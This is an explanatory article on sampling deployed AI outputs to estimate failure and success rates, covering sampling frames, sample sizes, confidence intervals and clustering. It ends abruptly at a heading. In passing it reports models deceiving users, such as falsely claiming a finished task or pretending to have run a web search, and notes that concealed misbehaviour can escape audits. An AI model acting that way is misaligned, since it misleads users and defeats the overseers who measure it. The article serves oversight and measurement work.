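# Sampling AI outputs to estimate quality and safety in deployment

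## What is being estimated, and from which outputs

Sampling AI outputs means taking a limited number of a deployed system's responses, checking each one carefully, and using the results to estimate how often the system succeeds or misbehaves overall. AI developers use it to report how many of a model's replies per 100,000 break a content rule, or what share of users' tasks a coding agent finishes.

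People sample AI outputs because there are too many to read. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumers sent ChatGPT 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many as a year earlier. At one minute a message, about 5.5 million reviewers would need eight hours to read one day's messages. Expert judgement is scarcer still. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed a little over 1,800 responses for OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Language models can grade far faster. Pinterest uses them to label over a million items a day, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). But a million is less than 0.05% of ChatGPT's daily messages, and people still have to check the labels.

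### Populations, frames and samples

Every claim about a rate needs a unit, the thing that someone counts and grades. It can be a reply, a whole conversation, a task, a user, or a tool call (a step in which the model runs a search, say, or edits a file). The population is the full set of units that the claim covers, for example every reply a chat app gave in March. The target rate is the true share of those units that succeed or fail by a stated rule. If the population holds N units, and y equals 1 for a unit that fails and 0 for one that does not, the target rate is

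p = (y₁ + y₂ + … + y_N) / N

Evaluators never observe p, since that would require a verdict on all N units. They draw units from a sampling frame, the list or log of units available to sample, which may omit part of the population.

A probability sample gives every unit in the frame a known chance, above zero, of selection. The chances need not be equal. A team might take one chat reply in 1,000 and one agent task in 100, so that each sampled reply stands for 1,000 replies and each sampled task for 100 tasks. That number, one divided by the unit's chance of selection, is the unit's weight (w), and the estimate of p is the weighted count of failures divided by the weighted count of everything in the sample:

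p̂ = Σwy / Σw

Complaints and thumbs-down ratings are not a probability sample, because nobody knows the chance that a given user will send one. Dobi and colleagues note that users under-report many harms, sometimes because they went looking for the bad content. At Pinterest, the measured rate of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed reports. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, that users had submitted as feedback. They saw a rise over about a year in exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, but could not tell how much of it came from a change in who was sending feedback.

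In this example, the developer and all the numbers are fictional. The developer's system has three output streams, each made up of everything the system produces through one channel. The streams come from a chat app, a set of coding agents, and automated jobs that other companies' software sends through the API (the interface for programs). The unit is one finished request.

| Stream | Share of traffic | Failure rate | Units per million | Failures per million |
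|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80% | 0.2% | 800,000 | 1,600 |
| Coding agents | 15% | 2% | 150,000 | 3,000 |
| Automated API jobs | 5% | 10% | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| All traffic | 100% | 0.96% | 1,000,000 | 9,600 |

The bottom row shows the pooled rate, a single rate computed over several groups together: 0.80 × 0.2% + 0.15 × 2% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.96%. No individual stream has a failure rate close to 0.96%. The API jobs make up 5% of the units but account for just over half of the failures.

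Suppose the developer draws 10,000 units at random from all three streams. On average the draw will contain 96 failures, but one draw may contain 85 and another 108. Variance measures this scatter between repeated draws. Bias is the difference between the average failure rate across all such draws and the target rate. The expected squared error equals the variance plus the square of the bias. Drawing more units reduces the variance but doesn't change the bias.

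A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that, over repeated samples, captures the target rate 95% of the time. A sample of 10,000 outputs with 96 failures gives an interval of roughly 0.77% to 1.15%. The usual interval accounts only for random variation in which outputs are sampled. If a grader misreads the rule or the log omits an entire product, the true rate can be well outside the interval.

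### Estimating a rate, or searching for failures

Much safety testing aims to find failures rather than estimate how often they occur in deployment. Red-teamers, who try to provoke a model into misbehaving, and the builders of hard test sets pick the inputs most likely to produce failures, so the share of failures in such a set applies only to that set.

Failure rates on prompts chosen to be hard can be far higher than rates in ordinary use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports results for OpenAI models both on prompts that had drawn misbehaviour before and in ordinary ChatGPT traffic. GPT-5.4 failed on 21.0% of the hard harassment prompts, but graders found harassment in only 63.4 of every 100,000 assistant turns (individual replies) in traffic, a rate about 330 times lower. For sexual content the ratio was about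 60, so no single factor converts one rate into the other. Hard prompts can also miss a change between models. Neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 failed on any of the extremism prompts, while the rate in traffic rose from 0.8 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.2 to 4.6 for GPT-5.4.

Random samples, by contrast, can miss rare failures. Williams and colleagues consider a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing one. OpenAI's announcement of the same work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives about one in 200,000 messages as the lowest rate its method can practically measure. For rarer failures, a deliberate search works better, because a single example proves that a failure can happen, though it doesn't show how often.

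### Capability rates and safety rates

A capability rate is the share of tasks the system completes, and a safety rate is the share of units that violate a rule. We calculate both the same way, but they behave differently in practice.

Capability rates depend heavily on what people ask for. For its Economic Index reports, Anthropic measures success by having Claude answer the same set of questions about every conversation in a sample. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that success rates were lower for more complex work in two million transcripts from November 2025, half from the Claude.ai chat product and half from the API. A model can therefore appear to get worse because its users have started to trust it with harder tasks. The rate also depends on who the users are. In the March report of the same series, Anthropic (2026) found a 10% higher success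 rate among people who had used Claude for longer, and neither their choice of tasks nor their country explained the difference. Experience may have taught them to use Claude better, or early adopters may have been more skilled to begin with. Either way, a sampling frame with more long-standing users would yield a higher rate for the same model.

Safety failures are usually rare. Among the 20 kinds of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues tracked in GPT-5.4, the most common was stating as fact something that the model's reasoning indicated was untrue, at 322.3 per 100,000 turns. A random sample of 1,000 turns would contain about three such statements and, most likely, no extremism.

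With numbers this small, the choice of denominator matters. Suppose one message in 10,000 comes from a person in crisis, and the model answers 5% of those messages badly. The failure rate is then 5% for messages from people in crisis and one in 200,000 across all traffic. A developer that publishes only the rate across all traffic leaves out the figure a worried parent would want, but the rate for people in crisis doesn't show on its own how common the situation is.

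Some failures count as both quality and safety problems. For example, Williams and colleagues list a category for replies in which the model falsely claims to have finished a task, at 259.1 per 100,000 turns. A grader who asks whether the task got done would count those replies along with a much larger number of honest failures, while a grader who asks whether the model misled the user would count only the false claims. Graders must also be able to apply the rule to the log. Sharma and colleagues wanted to know how often Claude leaves people with false beliefs or with choices they would regret, but a transcript rarely shows what a user values or goes on to do, so they mostly graded the potential for such harm. Their finding of severe reality distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand refers to that potential.

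### The unit changes the answer

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress or of unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. It gave each estimate as a share of users active in a given week and as a share of messages.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal thinking | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of ideation or intent) |
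| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

These rates measure what users bring to the chatbot, not how often the model fails. OpenAI calls them initial estimates that may change materially. One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

The share of users with signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages, and for attachment it is five times. This is because a user counts if any message in the week shows the sign, and most people send many messages. Chatterji and colleagues' totals for July 2025, 18 billion messages a week from 700 million users, average about 26 messages per user. If the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania were spread randomly across users, about 0.26% of users would have sent at least one, but OpenAI's figure is 0.07%. The messages must therefore be concentrated among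 fewer users, at roughly four per affected user, although OpenAI's heavy rounding means the true number could be anywhere from two to six. This clustering also reduces precision, because ten flagged messages from one person carry less information than ten from ten people.

The suicide row needs more care because its two figures differ in definition as well as in unit. Only the message figure includes implicit signs. If both figures used the narrower definition, the message share would be lower, and the ratio of user share to message share would be higher than the apparent three to one.

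Which figure a developer should report depends on the question. Estimating how many people may need help requires a count of users, and 0.15% of 700 million weekly users is about a million people. Messages are the right unit for measuring how often the model faces such a message and how it replies. User rates also grow with the time window, because more people will show a sign at least once in a month than in a week, even if nobody's behaviour changes. A "user" is normally an account, and Chatterji and colleagues expect their count of accounts to be somewhat higher than the number of people, as one person may hold two.

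For agents the gap can be wider. If each tool call goes wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, 39% of tasks with 50 calls will contain at least one bad call (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). The developer could report either "1% errors" or "39% of tasks affected" for the same week. The choice of unit would also change the shares of traffic in the invented example, because coding agents would make up far more than 15% if the developer counted tool calls.

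Sampling can unintentionally change the unit. For one sample, Chatterji and colleagues picked about 1.1 million conversations at random and took one message from each. In such a design, a message in a two-message conversation is 25 times as likely to be selected as a message in a fifty-message conversation. The unweighted sample therefore represents conversations, and an analyst who wants to describe messages has to weight each one by the number of messages in its conversation.

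The grader can also see more than the unit being counted. Chatterji and colleagues give the made-up example of a user message that says only "10 more". It can't be classified without context, so their classifier also received up to ten earlier messages, in this case a request for cultural activities to do with teenagers. Safety graders need context too because, as OpenAI says of self-harm and threats to others, the signals can be spread across messages that look ordinary individually. A team that counts single replies should therefore still give the grader the conversation.

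### Counting by exposure

So far every unit has counted once. Exposure weighting counts a failure by how often people see it. Dobi and colleagues define the prevalence of violating content at Pinterest as the share of views that went to it on a given day. If C is the number of views an item received and Y is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, then

θ = ΣCY / ΣC

Suppose a public feed shows 1,000 AI-generated images, and ten of them break a rule. The violation rate by item is 1%. If the 990 acceptable images get 100 views each and the ten bad ones get one view each, the exposure-weighted rate is about 0.01%. If the bad ones get 1,100 views each instead, it is 10%. The generator behaved identically in both cases, so the rate by item is the right one for judging the generator, while the rate by view shows how much of what the audience saw broke the rule.

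The distinction hardly matters for private chat, where one person reads each reply, but it does matter when the system serves a stored answer to thousands of people or when agent-written code runs on many machines.

### What the frame leaves out

Developers rarely sample from everything they run. Chatterji and colleagues left out people who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, deleted conversations, banned or deactivated accounts, people who were not logged in, and all business and education plans. Williams and colleagues excluded API traffic and any conversation with an attached file, among other things, and say that their rates best represent the conversations that remained. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft 365 Copilot, covers the workplace users that consumer studies miss, but not educational institutions or data that Microsoft must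 keep within its EU Data Boundary. Researchers outside the companies mostly have to rely on public collections such as WildChat, whose users agreed to have their chats released, and OpenAI suspects that volunteered chats represent sensitive use poorly.

There are decent reasons for most of these exclusions, above all privacy, but the excluded traffic may fail at a different rate. Leaving out banned accounts is an obvious worry for a safety estimate, since many of those users presumably lost access for seeking the outputs it is meant to measure. People may delete the conversations that went worst. Newer products can be missing because nobody has connected them to the pipeline yet. Anthropic (2026) says in its June report on the Economic Index that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use Claude, because long agentic sessions make up a growing share of use, and it changed its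 data collection in response.

A sampling frame can also leave out periods of time. A log that covers only office hours in California omits the working day in India and any batch jobs that customers run overnight. Uneven coverage is a milder problem than missing hours. The Copilot study sampled 15,000 conversations a day for a week in February 2026, so two-sevenths of its sample came from a weekend, which is probably more than a weekend's share of office work. Weights can correct this because every day is in the sample, but they can't make up for hours from which nothing was sampled.

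A larger sample does not help either. Let m be the share of the population that is missing from the frame. The resulting bias is

bias = m × (rate inside the frame − rate outside it)

A larger sample does not correct for outputs missing from the sampling frame. Suppose the invented developer has no access to its customers' API jobs. The frame then holds only chat and coding agents, and their joint failure rate is 0.46% / 0.95, or about 0.48%, half the true rate of 0.96%. A random sample of 10,000 from this frame will typically give a 95% interval of about 0.35% to 0.62%. A sample of a million, which takes a hundred times as much grading, will typically give about 0.47% to 0.50%, a narrower interval around the same wrong rate.

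The developer can still put bounds on the failure rate for all traffic if it knows what share is missing, which it usually does, because counting requests requires no grading. The missing 5% could in principle fail never or always, so the overall rate lies between 0.46% and 5.46%, before allowing for sampling error. That range is too wide to be of much use, and grading a few hundred API jobs would narrow it far more than grading another million chats. If customers' contracts forbid even that, the developer should report 0.48% as the rate for chat and coding agents and state the share of traffic the figure does not cover.

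## Simple random samples and how large they must be

Once a developer has chosen a unit and a sampling frame, the most basic way to pick outputs for grading is a simple random sample, in which every possible set of n units in the frame has the same chance of selection. Every unit then has equal weight, so the estimated failure rate is the number of failures divided by n. Other designs often give more precise estimates for the same grading budget, but statisticians use simple random sampling as the baseline for judging them.

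### Drawing the sample from a log

The developer first chooses the time period and removes entries that are not units, such as duplicates left by automatic retries. It then gives each remaining unit a random number, sorts the list by that number and takes the first n. If the log is too large to sort, a program can instead hash each unit's ID (convert it into a number that looks random but comes out the same every time) and keep the units whose hash falls in the lowest thousandth of the range. From a million units, this keeps about 1,000, give or take 60. The hash needs its own secret key, because if a developer samples users with the same key it uses to assign them to product experiments, everyone in the sample may have been given the same experimental version.

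Shortcuts can make a sample non-random. The first 1,000 outputs after midnight come only from people using the system at that hour. Taking every 1,000th row works in most logs, but not in one made up of automated ten-row runs where only the last row of a run can fail. Every 1,000th row then falls at the same position in a run, so the sample contains either only last rows or no last rows.

A random sample can also become biased after it is drawn, if a grader skips a transcript that is too long or in a language they can't read and grades the next one instead. The skipped transcripts may well fail more often than the rest. They should stay in the sample, marked as ungraded, so that the developer can put bounds on the failure rate as it would for traffic missing from the sampling frame.

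For their study of ChatGPT, Williams and colleagues drew user turns uniformly from the eligible traffic and removed everything after the chosen turn in each conversation. Every eligible turn had the same chance of selection, which is necessary for estimating a rate per turn.

The sample size needed for a given precision hardly depends on the size of the log. Sampling without replacement multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − n/N, where n is the sample size and N is the number of units in the frame. For 10,000 outputs from a log of a million, the factor is 0.99, which narrows the confidence interval by only half a percent. A start-up with a million outputs a month therefore needs almost as large a sample as OpenAI to reach the same precision. A rule such as "grade 1% of traffic" produces too small a sample for a small product and a much larger one than necessary for a large product.

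### Estimating one rate

Each graded unit counts as 1 (failure) or 0, and the variance of such a score is p(1 − p), where p is the target rate. The average of n independent scores has variance p(1 − p)/n. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the target rate. In large samples the estimate follows a normal curve, so it falls within 1.96 standard errors of the target rate 95% of the time. If the developer wants a margin of d on either side, it sets d equal to 1.96 standard errors and solves for n:

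n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

Suppose a team expects a failure rate of 5% and wants to estimate it to within 1 percentage point with 95% confidence. It needs n = 3.84 × 0.0475 / 0.0001, or about 1,825 outputs. Halving the margin of error would quadruple that number. Estimating a task success rate of about 70% to within 3 points takes 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0009, or about 900 tasks.

The formula requires a guess at p, the rate the developer is trying to estimate. A small pilot or last month's figure will usually do, because a poor guess only changes the margin. If the rate turns out to be 8% instead of 5%, the 1,825 outputs give a margin of 1.24 points instead of 1. A developer with no estimate can use 50%, where the variance is largest, and a margin of 3 points then requires about 1,070 outputs.

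For rare failures a fixed margin makes little sense. An estimate of "0.05%, plus or minus 1 point" says almost nothing, so the margin should be a fraction of the rate itself. With a margin of 20% of the rate, the formula simplifies to a rule about failures: the sample should contain about 96 of them, because (1.96 / 0.2)² is 96. With a margin of 10% it should contain about 384. The number of outputs needed to collect 96 failures rises quickly as the rate falls:

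| Failure | Rate | Outputs needed for a margin of 20% of the rate |
|---|---|---|
| A common failure | 5% | 1,825 |
| The invented developer's overall rate | 0.96% | 9,900 |
| Harassment in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic | 63.4 per 100,000 | 151,000 |
| Extremism in the same traffic | 4.6 per 100,000 | 2.1 million |

Human graders can handle the sample sizes in the first two rows. The other rows require either automated grading or a design that concentrates sampling where failures occur.

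### Comparing two versions

To find out whether a new version is worse than the old one, the developer needs a much larger sample, for two reasons. Both estimates contain random error, and the developer wants a good chance of noticing a real rise. By convention the test raises a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing has changed and detects a real change of the planned size 80% of the time (its power). These choices contribute the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. If the old rate is p₁ and the new one p₂, each version needs

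n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.5% requires 7.84 × 0.024675 / 0.000025, or about 7,740 outputs per version. Raising the power to 90% increases this to about 10,400 per version.

Estimating a 1% rate to within half a point takes only about 1,520 outputs, but detecting a half-point rise reliably takes more. A test with 1,520 outputs per version would miss that rise about three times out of four. The formula can also be used in reverse to find the minimum detectable change for a given sample size. Two samples of 2,000 can reliably reveal a rise from 1% to about 2.1%, so "we found no significant change" would be weak reassurance about anything less than a doubling.

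Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought this kind of planning to language model tests. His version of the formula also covers pairing, in which both models answer the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for any model, so part of the random error is common to both scores and cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. The variance of the difference falls by twice the covariance of the two scores. If failures by the old and new versions have a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs about 3,950 prompts, each answered by both versions, instead of 7,740 for each. (In Miller's own illustration, with the same correlation, he puts the saving at a third. His inputs in fact give a half, so the 969 questions he says are needed to detect a 3-point difference should be about 730.)

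A developer can pair outputs by replaying logged prompts through a new model. In live traffic, each version gets its own prompts, so the covariance is zero and the unpaired figure applies. That figure is for one planned comparison of overall rates. Checking again every day raises the chance of a false alarm, and each subgroup of interest needs its own sample.

### Intervals when failures are few

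Once the sample is graded, the textbook 95% interval for the true rate is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the sample size. This formula assumes that the observed rate is approximately normally distributed and close to the true rate, and neither assumption is reliable when the sample contains few failures.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the interval on simulated evaluations whose true success rates they had set. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so even less often. When a model got everything right or everything wrong, the interval shrank to a single point, falsely implying no uncertainty. Near 0% or 100%, it could also include impossible values, such as a negative failure rate.

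Their paper's subtitle warns against using the method for samples smaller than "a few hundred datapoints". That threshold is far too low for safety rates, because the interval's accuracy depends on the number of failures in the sample. If a system fails 0.1% of the time, a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no failures, and the interval then runs from zero to zero. Across all such samples, the interval contains the true rate only about 63% of the time.

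The Wilson interval fixes most of this with one change. It keeps every candidate rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, but calculates the standard error from the candidate p instead of from p̂. Solving the resulting quadratic, with z = 1.96, gives

[ p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. If the sample contains k failures, the upper limit is the failure rate at which k or fewer failures would occur 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is the rate at which k or more would occur 2.5% of the time, or zero if k is zero.

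| Result | Textbook | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 failures in 1,000 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 0.38% | 0% to 0.37% |
| 3 in 1,000 | −0.04% to 0.64% | 0.10% to 0.88% | 0.06% to 0.87% |
| 96 in 10,000 | 0.77% to 1.15% | 0.79% to 1.17% | 0.78% to 1.17% |

With 96 failures, the choice of method no longer matters. For small counts, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval that initially treats all rates as equally likely. They consider the Clopper-Pearson interval too wide in practice. SciPy, a standard Python library, can calculate either the Wilson or the Clopper-Pearson interval with one line of code.

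Their simulations spread the true success rate evenly between 0 and 1, but safety failures are rare, so the true rate is close to one end of that range. There, the 95% Wilson interval can contain the true rate much less than 95% of the time. With 1,000 outputs and a true failure rate just under 0.018%, it does so only 84% of the time, because a single failure is enough to push its lower limit above the true rate. This error makes the system look worse than it is, so a developer can tolerate it. Wilson and Clopper-Pearson give nearly the same upper limits. Wilson is a sensible default, but Clopper-Pearson is better for someone who has to guarantee at least 95% coverage whatever the true rate.

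### What zero failures can prove

Suppose graders check 3,000 outputs and find no failures. The true rate is presumably low, but how low? If it were p, the chance of a clean sample would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the rate at which that chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n = 2.996/n ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Zero failures in 3,000 outputs gives an upper bound of about 0.1%. This bound puts the whole 5% allowance for error on one side, whereas the intervals in the table above put 2.5% on each side, so their upper limit with zero failures is about 3.7/n.

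Under this rule, a developer needs to grade 30,000 outputs and find no failures to claim a failure rate below one in 10,000. To claim a rate below one in 10 million, it needs to grade 30 million and find none.

A test that allows no failures is also hard to pass. A system that fails once in 2,000 outputs, half the 0.1% limit, has only a 22% chance of producing 3,000 outputs without a failure. Even a system that fails at a tenth of the limit will produce at least one failure about a quarter of the time. The numerator in the bound rises from 3.0 to 4.7 with one failure and to 6.3 with two. The developer can't discard the failure, fix that one case and report the other 2,999 outputs as a sample with no failures. It can draw a larger sample, but it should decide in advance how many failures it will accept in how many outputs.

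### OpenAI's detection threshold

The same calculation can show how common a new kind of misbehaviour could be and still escape notice. Williams and colleagues wanted to claim that GPT-5.4 had introduced no new type of misaligned behaviour above some rate in ChatGPT, and they registered their definition of that rate before inspecting the data. Their sample contained about 700,000 items. They assumed that their audit would recognise a new type if it occurred at least ten times in the sample, and that there were at most ten new types. They allowed a 5% chance of missing any type above that rate.

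Splitting the 5% across ten possible types leaves 0.5% for each. The threshold θ is then the lowest rate at which the sample would contain fewer than ten occurrences with a probability of at most 0.5%:

Pr[ Binomial(700,000, θ) < 10 ] ≤ 0.05 / 10

The answer is about 2.86 per 100,000. At that rate the expected number of occurrences in the sample is 20, and a count below ten would be very bad luck. Adding the requirements one at a time shows what each of them costs:

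| Requirement, with 700,000 items | Detectable rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| One occurrence, one possible type (the rule of three) | 0.43 |
| One occurrence, up to ten types | 0.76 |
| Ten occurrences, up to ten types | 2.86 |

Most of the increase comes from requiring ten occurrences. That requirement seems worth the increase, since a single odd reply among 700,000 is easy to overlook or dismiss as a one-off.

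The audit of GPT-5.4's production traffic found no new type of misbehaviour. How reassuring this is depends on the assumption of perfect recall, meaning that the audit catches every pattern that occurs ten times or more. If it needed 20 occurrences, the detection threshold would rise to about 4.8 per 100,000. Some kinds of misbehaviour, most obviously a model concealing what it is doing, may be invisible to the audit however often they occur, in which case no threshold applies to them. The evidence for the audit's sensitivity is limited, as Williams and colleagues acknowledge, because it comes from a single, fairly common behaviour. That behaviour was "calculator hacking", in which GPT-5.1 used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, and in retrospect the audit would have caught it.

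Even if we accept the threshold as stated, a lot of misbehaviour could fall below it. A new failure at a rate of 2.8 per 100,000 would be just under the threshold, yet it would have occurred over 70,000 times a day across all of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025.

### Several outputs from one conversation

All the formulas so far assume that the grade of one unit doesn't help predict the grade of another. Turns from the same conversation break that assumption. If the model misunderstands the user in the third turn, it will probably still misunderstand them in the fourth.

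The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures how alike two units from the same group are, from 0 (no more alike than any two units) to 1 (identical). Suppose a developer draws conversations at random and grades m turns in each. The sum of the m scores in one conversation contains m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each of them ρ times as large as a variance. The variance of the estimate is therefore larger than for independent turns by the factor

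design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

With ten turns per conversation and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7. Dividing the sample size by the design effect gives the effective sample size, so 10,000 turns from 1,000 conversations give about as much information as 2,700 independent turns. An interval that treats all 10,000 turns as independent is only about half as wide as it should be. Planning a sample requires multiplying by the design effect instead, so the 1,825 outputs needed for a 5% failure rate become about 6,750 turns, from 675 conversations.

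Conversations of unequal length raise the design effect further. If half have two turns and half have 18, the average is still ten, but most of the turns come from the long conversations. The correct m is the sum of the squared lengths divided by the sum of the lengths, which is 16.4 here, and the design effect rises to 5.6.

This penalty comes from how the sample is drawn. A simple random sample of turns from a log of billions rarely includes two from the same conversation, and the variance of the estimated failure rate is p(1 − p)/n however strongly failures cluster in the traffic. Sampling whole conversations is still attractive because a grader has to read the context anyway and can label the other turns with little extra effort.

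For chat turns, ρ depends on the product and the failure, and measurements from benchmarks cover nearly the whole range. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between maths problems made from the same template with different names and numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between draws, but with 100 problems from ten templates it was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was only 0.037 for a typical coding agent. Yet 40 tasks from two repositories gave only as much information as about 26 tasks drawn at random, because the effect of even a small correlation grows with the number of tasks taken from each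 repository, which here was 20.

A developer that has already graded whole conversations can correct the interval afterwards by using clustered standard errors, as Miller recommends. The analyst subtracts the average score from each turn's score and adds up the differences within each conversation. The analyst then squares these totals, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the number of turns. If failures bunch together in the same conversations, the totals are large and so is the standard error. On DROP, a test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one, so the questions gave about as precise an estimate as 1,000 independent questions would have.

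This correction needs a good number of groups. When Qiu used a similar method, resampling whole repositories, the 95% intervals contained the true value 53% of the time with two repositories and never with one. A sample from a single source holds no information about how much sources differ. Qiu got much better intervals by estimating ρ from earlier results and multiplying the width of the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. On SWE-bench, results from ten other agents were enough to predict the loss of precision for a typical new agent, and results from three did nearly as well. A developer with a few large API customers has much the same problem as an evaluator with two repositories, and its best available guide to ρ may be last quarter's data from many customers.

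### More prompts or more answers per prompt

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model can succeed on a prompt once and fail on it the next time. A log contains one answer per prompt, but a developer who replays prompts through a model can collect several answers to each. With 500 gradings available, the developer has to decide whether to grade one answer to each of 500 prompts or five answers to each of 100 prompts.

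The variance of the score has two parts. One comes from which prompts happen to be in the sample (B, the variance between prompts) and one from which answers the model happens to give (W, the average variance within a prompt). In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) these are the data variance and the prediction variance. With N prompts and R answers to each,

variance = (B + W/R) / N

Collecting more answers per prompt reduces only the contribution of the within-prompt variance W, while adding prompts also reduces that of the between-prompt variance B. For 500 prompts answered once, the variance of the estimate is (B + W)/500, and for 100 prompts answered five times it is (5B + W)/500. The second variance is 1 + 4ρ times the first, where ρ = B/(B + W). This is the design effect again, with answers grouped by prompt instead of turns grouped by conversation.

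Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured ρ by running 16 models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems, under two prompts. The median ρ was 0.744. About 80% of the time, a model either passed a problem on all five runs or failed it on all five, so the second run mostly repeated the first run's result. At that correlation, 100 problems answered five times give about as much information as 126 problems answered once. For a success rate of 70%, the margin of error is 8 points, compared with 4 points for 500 separate problems. Even an unlimited number of repeats would have narrowed the interval from one run per problem by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the least consistent one.

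These figures come from one set of problems and a fairly low temperature, the setting that controls how random the answers are. W would be larger with more randomness or more problems of middling difficulty. Miller works through a case in which prompts are spread evenly from impossible to trivial and ρ is one third. Repeating prompts helps more in that case, since a second answer to each prompt cuts the variance by a third, but doubling the number of prompts would cut it by half.

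*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports on 12,000 answers to a single open-ended task, thinking up uses for plastic bottles. Differences between repeated answers accounted for 11% to 34% of the total variance, and some models' rankings changed a great deal from one answer to the next. That is a good reason not to rank models on one answer to one prompt. But it isn't a reason to prefer repeats to new prompts for open-ended tasks, because the share for programming is similar, at about 26% based on Zhou and colleagues' median of 0.744.

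The case for repeating rests mostly on cost. If a new prompt costs c₁ to obtain and each answer costs c₂ to generate and grade, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of answers per prompt is

R = √( (W/B) × (c₁/c₂) )

On their data, repeating a problem becomes worthwhile once a new problem takes more than about 3.5 times as much effort as another answer. A hard problem that an expert has to write and check easily takes that much, but a prompt from a log takes almost none. The formula also gives the best number of turns to grade per conversation. If ρ is 0.3 and opening and understanding a conversation takes five times as long as grading one further turn, the best number is three or four, and grading all ten wastes effort.

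Repeats are also the right choice when the prompts are the whole population. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) of its guidance document AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. If a pharmacy chatbot must answer 100 specified dosing questions correctly, the target is benchmark accuracy. B then drops out of the formula because the target includes no other questions, and only more answers can reduce the uncertainty. If the developer wants to know how the chatbot handles customers' questions in general, the target is generalized accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found that ignoring this difference and treating all the runs as independent produced an interval about half as wide as it should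 have been for new problems and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed set.

NIST also recommends a more elaborate approach, a generalized linear mixed model, which estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each AI system. On data from 22 language models, it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did, but it requires more assumptions about how difficulty varies. This guidance concerns benchmarks, as does NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which in January 2026 announced a companion draft on running and reporting such tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI institutes, also addresses benchmarks in its *Best Practice* (2026), where it advises outside evaluators to weigh the number of test items and repeated trials against the budget. The same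 calculations apply to live traffic, but there the sample has to be drawn from a sampling frame of logged outputs, which a benchmark doesn't have.

Miller advises against reducing W by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model answer each prompt the same way every time. A prompt that the model gets right 60% of the time becomes one it always gets right, and a 40% prompt becomes one it always gets wrong, so the differences between prompts grow. In his example, the variance between prompts triples. More importantly for a deployed product, the developer would be measuring a different system from the one its users have.

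A larger sample cannot average out the effects of some choices, including temperature. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) separates the random effects of items, prompt wording and repeated runs, which shrink as the sample grows, from the fixed effects of temperature, the model and the scoring method. If two reasonable scoring rules give failure rates of 2% and 3%, grading another 10,000 outputs under one of them will not resolve the difference, so the developer should publish both rates.

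## Stratified samples and how to divide the grading budget

In a simple random sample, the number of units from each part of the traffic depends on chance. If the invented developer draws 10,000 requests at random from its three streams, about 8,000 will be chats, which rarely fail, and only about 500 will be API jobs, which account for over half of all failures. In a stratified sample, the developer divides the sampling frame into non-overlapping groups, called strata, and chooses how many units to draw at random from each.

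### From strata to an estimate

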